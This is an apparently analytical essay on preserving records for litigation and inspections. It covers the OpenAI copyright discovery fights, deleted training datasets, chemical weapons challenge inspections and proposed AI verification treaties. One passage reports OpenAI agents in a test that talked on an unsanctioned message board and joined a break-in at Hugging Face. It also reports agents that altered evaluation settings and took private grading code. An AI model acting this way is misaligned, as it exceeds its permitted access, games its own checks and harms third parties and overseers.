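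In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with the requirement that discovery be proportionate. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Wang could not see why OpenAI would spend time and money de-identifying 20 million chats if it had never meant to produce them, and wrote that neither explanation boded well for the company.

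Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. According to the publishers' summary, he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning fits chats in long-term storage but is much less convincing for deleted and temporary chats, which OpenAI normally does not keep. His ruling therefore offers only limited support for an order as broad as Wang's.

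OpenAI had already produced the sample on 15 December, but an AI tool had made about 19 billion redactions in it. Wang worked out that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before fact discovery ended.

Lidgett's *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (2026) reported that month that the two sides were already fighting over sanctions for the missing logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang put off deciding a sanctions request but ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Those logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text.

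### The July 2026 sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers filed a much larger motion for sanctions. In *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported the motion's central accusation, that OpenAI was hiding important evidence. The motion's claims are allegations, and the public version redacts much of the testimony behind them.

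The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. They also say that more than a million logs, 5 per cent of the sample, disappeared after Wang's order, and that OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Those two figures add up to about 1.7 million, but elsewhere in the motion the publishers put the total at over two million, or 10 per cent.

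Whether the lost logs differed from the rest matters more than how many were lost. According to OpenAI, the publishers had estimated that 0.006 per cent of the logs might be relevant. At that rate, a sample of 20 million would contain about 1,200 relevant logs. If users deleted relevant and irrelevant chats equally often, replacing a million deleted logs with surviving ones would change that number very little. But if deleted chats were ten times as likely to be relevant as surviving ones, the original sample would have contained about 1,740 relevant logs, and the replacement sample would have almost a third fewer.

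The publishers argue that the losses did skew the sample, so that it underrepresents chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online while answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Those chats could show ChatGPT using the publishers' current articles, not just text it had learned in training. Almost all the other logs OpenAI produced contain no such chats.

The allegation that OpenAI ignored Wang's order is harder to assess. The publishers say OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, in effect testified that the company considered complying, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. But the October stipulation, which the publishers agreed to, refers to data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order, so it must have taken some steps, though they may have been inadequate. In February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

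The date of each deletion also matters. The publishers say the losses occurred between the agreement on the sample and its production in December 2025, but the duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September. Deleting a log in August could therefore breach the order, but by November a deletion could breach only the general duty to preserve evidence. The stipulation also let OpenAI erase some European data it had already set aside. OpenAI still had a strong reason to protect every log in the sample, since it knew which ones the publishers wanted.

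### Who knows what OpenAI can search?

The most serious allegation may be that OpenAI misled the court about its search tools. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. In May, Monaco declared that the company had no mechanism to search a large set of decompressed logs for specific content, and that even a prototype would need dedicated engineering time.

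The publishers say he testified differently in April 2026, after Wang ordered him to testify again because he had been poorly prepared the first time. By their account, OpenAI's internal Project Giraffe had built tools to detect when models repeated copyrighted text. By June 2023, six months before the Times sued, the project had also assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them. If so, OpenAI spent months arguing about the cost and privacy risk of preparing 20 million chats when it already had a larger set with personal details removed.

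OpenAI said that Giraffe was designed to answer a different but closely related question. It also described the extra datasets as unrepresentative copies from the same pool of conversations that supplied the 20 million sample. When the publishers asked about the 78 million chats again in May 2026, OpenAI replied that they had been available for inspection since April 2025. The publishers found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long fight against producing them.

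Both accounts could be partly true. The 78 million conversations are about 0.13 per cent of 60 billion, so a company might be able to search that many without being able to search the full store. OpenAI had also disclosed in May 2025 that it could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of chats. But the publishers had asked it to search each month's logs before deleting or compressing them, and for that request, being able to search one month mattered more than being able to search the whole store.

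Neither the publishers nor Wang could check such statements from outside. In the Google cases, a plaintiff could at least look at the chat software and find the history setting. Outsiders may be unable to see an AI developer's internal search tools, and a lawyer can describe those tools accurately while leaving out the useful part. It would be better to ask what the developer has ever searched, with which tools, and on how much data, and to have an engineer answer under oath early in the case. In this case, that did not happen until April 2026, more than two years after the suit began.

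### The replies

OpenAI responded to the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August 2026. It accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the conduct at issue routine in heavily contested cases and said the publishers had mischaracterised events.

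Effort on that scale deserves some weight, but it does not answer the specific claims about deletion after the order or about Giraffe. OpenAI had defended itself more directly in its May 2025 brief, where it said that it had told the Times what it was deleting and why, that its users had chosen which chats to remove, and that it had kept billions of others. It argued that its steps were therefore reasonable, that the publishers had suffered no prejudice, and that its openness was inconsistent with an intent to deprive. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* also accuses the newspaper of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

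This is a good defence to the most severe sanctions for conduct before May 2025. OpenAI had disclosed the policy, so a court would need more than continued deletion to infer intent. The defence is weaker after Wang's order, because Rule 37(b) lets a judge punish disobedience without finding intent to deprive. The publishers cite New York decisions in which negligence was enough. Their argument about intent relies mainly on Giraffe, since a company that denies having a search tool while the searchable data disappears looks much worse than one that follows its privacy policy.

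As sanctions, the plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample for any purpose, but let them use it to show how ChatGPT works. They also want a finding that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, which OpenAI could not dispute and the jury would have to accept. They are asking for their costs as well.

That finding would go beyond repairing the loss. If the surviving logs contain few copied articles, the deleted logs would have to be very different to prove systematic copying, and barring OpenAI from pointing this out could remove its best rebuttal. It seems easier to justify excluding the sample as a measure of how often copying occurs, if the losses skewed it, and awarding the publishers costs for any time they wasted because of inaccurate statements about search.

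Microsoft also objected, although the publishers had not accused it of destroying anything. It warned of "spillover prejudice", according to MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026). The concern is fair, because a jury told to accept that ChatGPT systematically copied articles would struggle to set that aside when judging OpenAI's partner and co-defendant. The judge could tell jurors that the finding binds only OpenAI, but they would be considering the same product and the same outputs. Awarding costs or limiting OpenAI's own use of the sample would affect Microsoft much less.

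There is no sign of a ruling on the motion. OpenAI's page on the lawsuit lists developments up to 30 October 2026 and mentions none. The list is selective, but OpenAI would probably have included a ruling in its favor. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that the parties in the authors' case had finished their written arguments on summary judgment, which would let the judge decide the case without a trial, and that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

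### The deleted books

The authors' complaint about lost evidence concerns training data. The Class Plaintiffs (2025), who are suing on behalf of authors generally, say that in the summer of 2022 OpenAI deleted everything it had downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate library. This included two datasets that OpenAI called Books1 and Books2 in public and LibGen1 and LibGen2 internally. OpenAI told the authors in March 2024 that the datasets were gone.

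OpenAI (2025) responded that it had removed the datasets in July 2022 and that the last model trained on such data was GPT-3.5, which it no longer offers. The deletion came about 17 months before the Times sued and some months before ChatGPT was released. If OpenAI had no reason to expect litigation then, it was free to delete the datasets. It might even have had a good reason to, since a company that discovers it holds pirated books can reduce the wrong by deleting them. Copyright owners would normally welcome that, unless they needed the copies as evidence.

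The authors suing OpenAI say it consulted its in-house lawyers and outside litigation counsel before the deletion. Rambus had also taken legal advice before it shredded its files, but its lawyers were helping it prepare to sue. Seeking advice about pirated books does not by itself prove that OpenAI foresaw a particular lawsuit. The content of the advice would be much better evidence.

OpenAI claimed that the advice was privileged, and Wang found that it had changed its position on this several times. She ordered OpenAI to hand over written communications with its in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, according to the New York Daily News (2025), one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI said it would appeal. In July 2026, the author plaintiffs were still planning their own spoliation motion over the books data.

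This may be a bigger gap than the missing chats for anyone who wants to know what went into a model. A developer can finish using a training dataset long before outsiders know the model exists. A duty to preserve records that begins only when a dispute is foreseeable would come too late to save the dataset, even if the developer followed it perfectly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

After an accident at an AI developer, it can be much less clear when the duty to preserve records begins than it was in the Times's case. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents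 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

No court has yet ruled on when OpenAI's duty to preserve records began, so any date is an application of the reasonable-anticipation test. The duty began no later than 16 November, by which time OpenAI knew of the suit. For a possible claim by Hugging Face, it probably began in July, as soon as OpenAI knew that its agents had entered the company's systems. The victim and the cause were known, and the event was well outside ordinary business. The arguments against July are that a potential claim is not enough, as Judge Linn warned, and that the two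 companies might have settled the matter privately. But a reasonable company would have had trouble treating a lawsuit as a distant possibility.

A suit by a state over OpenAI's safeguards was harder to foresee in July, and California's suit in November does not prove that anyone should have expected one. August is a plausible date for the wider duty because METR, an outside evaluator, had by then described hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company. That report gave OpenAI good reason to expect public authorities to ask how this had happened. There is a reasonable but weaker argument for July.

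The choice of date affects which records survive. A hold for a claim by Hugging Face would cover the agents' logs, their message board and the test settings. California would also want to know who approved the test, who checked that the agents were isolated, and whether anyone had raised concerns. If staff had discussed these matters in a chat system that deletes messages after 30 days, a narrow hold in July would have let those messages disappear by the end of August, well before the state sued. Nothing in the public account suggests that OpenAI lost such records, and METR could hardly have counted the agents without detailed logs.

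Another difficulty is that a hold notice does not restrain AI agents that can reach the files it covers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. After an incident like this, the IT department would need to copy the logs immediately to a system the agents could not alter, even before anyone knew who might sue.

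## What international law does when a state withholds or destroys records

Judge Wang could order OpenAI to keep its logs because she had authority over both OpenAI and the publishers suing it. No judge has comparable authority over two states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between governments, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. States also have no general right to discovery from each other. Under Article 49 of its statute, the ICJ may "call upon" a government to produce a document, and it takes "formal note" of any refusal. It can't fine the officials responsible or seize the document.

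Arms control treaties bind governments rather than companies, so an international inspector who wants a company's records depends on that company's government to demand them. If the government has never passed the necessary law, a company that deletes its files may have broken no rule, even if the state has breached the treaty by failing to make the company cooperate.

The ICJ can make something close to a preservation order while a case is pending. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence about alleged genocide against the Rohingya minority, and to report on its compliance within four months and every six months after that. The Gambia had brought the case about ten weeks earlier. That is fast for an international court, but a chat system that keeps messages for only 30 days would have replaced all its messages twice in that time.

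### Up to five days between notice and access

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to act without waiting for a court. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The request goes to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, and to its Executive Council, a committee of member states. The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and doing so requires the votes of three-quarters of all its members. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

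The timetable is in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of the deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, such as an airport.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW sends the state the request, with the location of the site |
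| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The inspectors reach the boundary and begin monitoring the exits |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state gives access inside the requested boundary |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

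The two sides can argue about the boundary for up to 72 hours, from hour 36 to hour 108. Even with the minimum notice, a state can therefore take 120 hours, or five days, to let the inspectors in. Nobody has to record what leaves the site during the first 24 hours, and the state may keep the record itself during the next 24. The inspectors may not reach the fence until the last 72 hours.

The timetable is tighter at plants the state has declared to the OPCW. Inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours and, for most kinds of declared plant, get inside within another three. With the minimum notice of 12 hours, the total is 39 hours.

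Monitoring the exits works best against someone trying to remove drums or shells, which need a lorry. Inspectors may examine cargo vehicles as they leave, subject to negotiated limits, but the text exempts departing staff and their personal cars. An employee could leave with a hard drive in a coat pocket, or delete files without leaving the site. Inspectors may also take air, soil and wipe samples around the site, because chemicals tend to leave residues, but they have no equivalent test for erased messages.

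### What the treaty text says about records

Part X contains little about records. Staff at the site must brief the inspectors on "the availability of facility personnel and records". Under the Annex's general rules, in Part II, inspectors may examine records they consider relevant, but in a challenge inspection the two sides negotiate how much access and which information the state provides. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover computers and log off its systems. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

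Neither Article IX nor Part X expressly forbids deleting data between the request and the inspectors' entry. A state that wiped a server to frustrate the inspection would still probably breach Article IX, which requires it to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance and to enable the inspectors to do their job. It would be much harder to show that automatic deletion breaches this duty. If a laboratory's system erased messages on schedule during the five days, the state could argue that it had opened the site on time and that the treaty did not require it to change its software.

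The main consequence of poor cooperation is a critical report. The inspectors must assess "the degree and nature of access and cooperation granted", and the Council then considers whether the state has broken the Convention. It can recommend action to the full conference of members, which may suspend some of the state's rights and refer grave cases to the United Nations. The text has no rule on whether the Council may presume that missing records were unfavourable. The Council's members are governments with allies and enemies, so its decision would probably depend as much on politics as on the evidence.

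The OPCW has sometimes asked for something like a hold. Before visiting a Syrian military base in January 2026, its staff advised the Syrian authorities to secure undeclared items in place because some might count as chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2026). Security concerns had already delayed the visit. The advice suited a government that was cooperating, and it concerned physical objects.

### A procedure no state had used by July 2025

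In its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the OPCW reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Members have instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The organisation trains for challenge inspections, but 51 states had not designated the points of entry that its teams would use.

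Uzumcu (2024), a former head of the OPCW, recalls that reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. He writes that members should normally have requested a challenge inspection, "but no member country was willing to do it". *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after an attack in the town of Douma, instead of launching air strikes.

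The same question has come up over Sudan. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, the United States accuses Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024 and has imposed sanctions. In 2026 the Washington Post described videos, documents and messages that pointed to a secret programme to make chlorine bombs. The National (2026) reported in September that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, a milder step than a challenge inspection, which remained possible. On 23 November the OPCW's director-general said that the Council was still considering the matter and asked members to share what they knew, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). A week later, Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*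 (2026) also described the Council's examination as continuing. None of these reports mentions a request for a challenge inspection.

Article IX gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification but does not require it to preserve anything in the meantime. By the end of November, Sudan had known about the request for more than eleven weeks. If a member did demand an inspection, Sudan would get 12 hours' notice, but anyone who wanted to destroy flight logs or messages would already have had months to do it. A duty to preserve records that began with the inspection request would come too late. The leaked copies may by now be better evidence than anything left on the army's own computers.

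### How the duty reaches a US company

In the United States, regulations apply the Convention's obligations to private companies. Any company can face a challenge inspection, even one that has never had to declare a chemical, according to *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The company has four hours to consent after receiving notice. If it does not, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. The US law implementing the Convention also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the Convention doesn't contain.

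Those procedures include no instruction to stop deleting records. BIS's *Inspection of Records and Recordkeeping* sets out the relevant duties, which are in Part 721 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that must file declarations or reports about its chemicals must keep the supporting documents for five years from the due date or the filing date, whichever is later. Facilities subject to routine inspection must also keep records of declared chemicals moving into, around and out of the site.

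This standing duty to keep records covers a narrow range of documents and applies to companies that already report to the government. An undeclared laboratory making a banned chemical would be an obvious target for a challenge inspection, but it might have filed no reports and so have no supporting documents to keep.

Part 721 also has a rule for records that the government has asked to see. Once BIS or another authorised US agency makes "a formal or informal request for a certain record or records", the company may not destroy or dispose of them "without the written authorization of the requesting entity". A telephone call might be enough to count as a request. The rule is much simpler than Rule 37(e) because it applies whether or not the company foresaw a dispute, and the ban doesn't require intent.

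The rule applies only when a US agency makes the request, so an OPCW request for an inspection does not trigger it. It also protects only "certain" records, which suggests that the agency has to identify what it wants. A request for a named shipping log would clearly count, but a request for every message about a plant might be disputed. An agency that has not yet seen the site may not know which log or whose messages to ask for.

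BIS could reduce the delay by sending a request for records with the notice of inspection. The regulations don't require the notice to include one, but they don't prevent BIS from adding it. If BIS waited for the inspectors to ask for a document at the site, the company might already have had several days to delete it lawfully. Records that must be kept for five years would be protected in the meantime, but most emails and chats would not.

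The same prohibition appears in the US rules for international nuclear inspections, according to CustomsMobile's *Destruction or disposal of records*, and BIS also applies it to export controls. Under Part 721, a company that keeps reproductions instead of the originals must use a system that keeps an unalterable record of every change, who made it and when. A similar record revealed who had shortened their Signal timers in the WWE case.

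Penalties depend more on the company's state of mind. CustomsMobile's *Violations* reproduces a State Department regulation that forbids anyone to willfully impede an authorised inspection or willfully fail to keep a required record. Section 1519, the US statute against destroying records to obstruct an agency, could also apply to deliberate deletion. Other members of the Convention must pass their own implementing laws, so a company's duty to keep its files can differ between countries even when the treaty and the inspectors are the same.

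### What tribunals infer from a state's silence

International tribunals have had to decide cases in which a government held the best evidence and would not produce it. The ICJ faced this problem in its first contentious case, *Corfu Channel*. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In April 1949, the Court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents the injured state from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

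The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the minefield, because Albania had been watching the strait closely and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookout posts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The Court based its inference on geography and Albania's conduct, not on a missing document.

Britain also withheld records. Albania claimed that the British warships were not on an innocent passage, and the Court asked Britain for the naval orders under which they had sailed. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court did see a telegram in which the Admiralty asked whether the Albanian government had "learnt to behave themselves", which gave Albania's suspicion some basis. Even so, the Court would not draw from the refusal "any conclusions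 differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". It found the passage lawful, partly because the ships' guns had been in their normal peacetime position.

Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The Court unanimously held that the operation violated Albania's sovereignty. A government may not enter another state's territory to seize evidence, even if it fears that state will destroy it.

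In its genocide case against Serbia, which the ICJ decided in February 2007, Bosnia sought complete minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the political body that directed the Yugoslav army. Serbia had supplied them to the criminal tribunal trying its former president Slobodan Milošević, but the versions available to Bosnia had large parts blacked out. Serbia said the hidden passages were military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to demand unredacted copies and, failing that, to shift the burden of proof to Serbia.

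The Court did neither. It pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the criminal tribunal, and said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion about drawing an inference. It required "fully conclusive" proof for an accusation as serious as genocide. It found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but was not responsible for committing it. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the minutes could reasonably be expected to shed light on the central questions, and that the Court should at least have been more willing to draw inferences.

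The dissent is persuasive that the Court should have asked for the full minutes. Article 49 let the Court call for them and record a refusal, and it had used that power in *Corfu Channel*. Having other evidence was a weaker reason not to ask than it seems, because the minutes might have shown what Belgrade's leaders knew and ordered, while much of the other material concerned events in Bosnia. But this doesn't mean a refusal should have been enough to prove genocide.

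The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, gave a fuller explanation in *Canada–Aircraft* in August 1999. Brazil claimed that a Canadian export agency had subsidised the sale of regional aircraft. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of one transaction, and Canada withheld them, saying the arrangements for protecting business secrets were inadequate. Brazil wanted the panel to infer that the details would have revealed a subsidy, but the panel declined.

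On appeal, the judges held that Canada had been legally obliged to answer, since otherwise any government could stop a panel from establishing the facts. They also confirmed that panels may draw inferences from a refusal, describing such an inference as a conclusion the panel could reasonably reach from the facts, including the refusal itself, and not as a punishment. The judges said they might well have drawn the inference in the panel's place, but Brazil had not shown that the panel abused its discretion by declining to, so Canada won on that point. Brazil brought a second case about Canadian aircraft financing and partly won it in 2002.

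### The arbitration rule

Arbitration has a clearer written rule. Private arbitrators decide a dispute by agreement of the parties, which often include governments, for example when a foreign investor sues one under a treaty. Many tribunals follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, last revised in 2020, either because the parties adopt them or as a guide. Under Article 9, if a party fails without satisfactory explanation to produce a document that the tribunal has ordered, the tribunal "may infer that such document would be adverse to the interests of that Party". The tribunal can also make a party that acted in bad faith pay more of the costs.

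A government has ways to avoid this. Its opponent must request specific documents or a narrow category and explain why they matter to the outcome. The government can object on grounds of "special political or institutional sensitivity", which include official secrecy, though the tribunal decides whether the grounds are compelling. A party may also object that a document has been lost or destroyed, if it shows that this is reasonably likely. The tribunal must then decide whether the loss was innocent.

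The rules impose no express duty to preserve documents. Under separate guidelines that the same association published in 2013, lawyers should inform their clients of the need to keep potentially relevant documents, including electronic ones that a retention policy would otherwise delete. This is a form of litigation hold, but it is only advice, and it applies only once arbitration is likely and only in proceedings where the parties or the tribunal choose to adopt the guidelines.

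Most of this law concerns withholding, as *Armory v Delamirie* did. Britain's orders, Serbia's minutes and Canada's loan details all still existed when the tribunals considered them. If a state has destroyed a record, a tribunal must decide whether the loss was deliberate, routine or accidental before it draws an inference. None of the three cases contains an equivalent of Rule 37(e) for making that decision.

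### Secrecy that pays and inferences that go wrong

If a tribunal doesn't draw adverse inferences, a government can improve its position by refusing to answer. The Appellate Body's reasoning on this is persuasive. If Canada could withhold the details of a loan and lose nothing, every government with a loan it wanted to hide would do the same. The incentive to withhold is stronger between states than in a US lawsuit, because an international court can't fine a state or hold it in contempt, and because the opponent is less likely to find another copy of a record held in a defence ministry's archive.

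But states have lawful secrets, and they guard harmless ones too. If a navy never releases its orders, a tribunal can infer almost nothing from its withholding one set, just as the routine deletion of a chat is weak evidence of its contents. A tribunal can infer more from a refusal when the government has been selective. Canada might have justified withholding commercial details from everyone, but the inference against it would have been much stronger if it had published the loans that looked good and hidden the rest. Serbia's blacked-out minutes fall between these cases. Someone had chosen which passages to hide, but a passage about troop positions and one about responsibility for killings could both have qualified as military secrets.

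A mistaken inference can also do far more damage than a wrong verdict in a dismissed employee's lawsuit. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of its chemical arsenal, without UN supervision or records that could prove it. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he could not rule out that they did. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, and American investigators later found no stockpiles. The missing records were only part of the case for war, but they made it very difficult for Iraq to show that the weapons were gone.

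Iraq's history partly supports both sides. Its government had obstructed inspectors for years and the missing proof was its own fault, so it was reasonable to deny it the benefit of the doubt. It was still wrong to conclude that the weapons existed. A tribunal can treat a refusal or a suspicious gap in the records as grounds for further inspections, an order for costs or a duty to explain, but require other evidence before finding that a state has committed a grave violation.

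That approach leaves some guilty governments unpunished, and a state with enough to hide might destroy its files and accept a bad report. The better response is to ask for sensitive records under conditions that protect them. A tribunal can let a few judges or an agreed expert read them in private, and a government that refuses even this has a much weaker claim that it is only protecting its secrets. The ICJ did not try anything like this with Serbia's minutes. But a private reading is possible only if the records still exist, so it cannot replace an early duty to preserve them.

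## A preservation duty triggered by an inspection request

No treaty in force lets one state demand an inspection of an AI developer in another, so a duty to preserve records for such an inspection is still hypothetical. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

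The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has a binding convention on AI, which had 21 signatures by September 2026 (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026). It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by the organisation's own members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch government's treaty database listed no date on which it took effect for the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Even in force, the convention would leave each member to supervise AI in its own territory, and it does not provide for challenge inspections.

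### What the proposals say about records

Researchers have drafted several schemes in which inspectors would depend on a developer's records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, inspectors would visit declared data centres and analyse logs of chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and are meant to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

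The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs and keep most AI chips in monitored facilities. Its challenge inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request one, and an Executive Council would decide whether it went ahead. The suspected state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

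The 24 hours run from the Council's decision, not from the request, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only by consensus. If either were the suspect, its government would learn of the request while the Council was still discussing it and could veto the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps both the accuser and the accused out of the equivalent vote. The draft's procedure for resolving disputes can give a suspect even more warning, because a member that raises a concern must notify the other state, which has five days to clarify the matter.

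Under the draft, a state must report all the code and data before a training run above a set size. Inspectors overseeing the move of chips into monitored facilities get "timely access" to records, and the treaty's technical body may require a chain of custody for each transfer. The rules on destroying hardware are strict. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip without oversight. The draft has no matching rule for data, and nothing in its articles on training, chips, inspections or disputes requires a state or developer to stop deleting digital records when someone requests an inspection.

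Its closest provision on obstruction forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by satellites and other national intelligence methods. Wiping a server to frustrate inspectors might fall under that provision, although the fit is awkward because it concerns remote monitoring. A deletion schedule set up years ago and left running almost certainly would not.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute, suggests that data centres keep a registry of their chips' activity. A verifier could then rerun some of the listed work to check that the entries were accurate. This would be impossible if the operator had deleted the code and data needed for the rerun. The report's executive summary also recommends inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, but it proposes no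 duty to preserve the underlying records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to national intelligence work. The paper comes closer to the law of spoliation than the other proposals do. A footnote suggests that a treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, or could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. One appendix covers storing sensitive data for verification, but the paper's summary includes no duty to suspend deletion.

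The fourth proposal, in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), is for an international agency built on top of national regulation. Data centres would send auditors regular usage reports, and inspectors would check these reports against what they found on site. Companies responsible for an unauthorised training run might face sanctions "depending on their culpability". In the section on these audits, Belfield does not say what a data centre must do with its records after it learns that inspectors are coming.

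### When the duty should begin

The preservation duty for AI inspections described below is therefore inferred from the court cases and the chemical weapons rules. No government has adopted any part of it.

The reasonable-anticipation test would be too uncertain for inspections, since two judges in the Rambus litigation applied it and reached dates about a year apart. A court has years to settle such a question, but an inspection may be over in a week. This suggests that the duty needs a fixed starting point, and the natural one is the moment the suspected state receives the request. Unlike Rambus, which chose when to sue, a developer does not choose when a rival government will ask for an inspection, though it may be able to guess.

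That date would still come too late when a dispute builds slowly, as it has over Sudan's alleged chemical weapons. A formal request for clarification should therefore also trigger the duty. It is written and dated, and the recipient learns from it what the other state suspects. But such requests are easy to send, so a hostile government could use them to burden a competitor's developers. To limit this, the treaty could require each request to name a site and a suspected activity, and could let the duty lapse after, say, 60 days if nobody has requested an inspection.

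Before either date, a developer could still lawfully delete data, such as logs, on an ordinary schedule, but deleting data to defeat an inspection should be unlawful. Section 1519 of the US criminal code offers a model, since it depends on the person's intent and can apply before an investigation begins.

### One request, hour by hour

Suppose a government suspects that a developer abroad carried out a prohibited training run. The run lasted five days and ended 33 days before the inspection request. The developer's chat system deletes messages after 24 hours, and its computers delete their activity logs after 30 days. The government had sent a formal request for clarification ten days before the inspection request.

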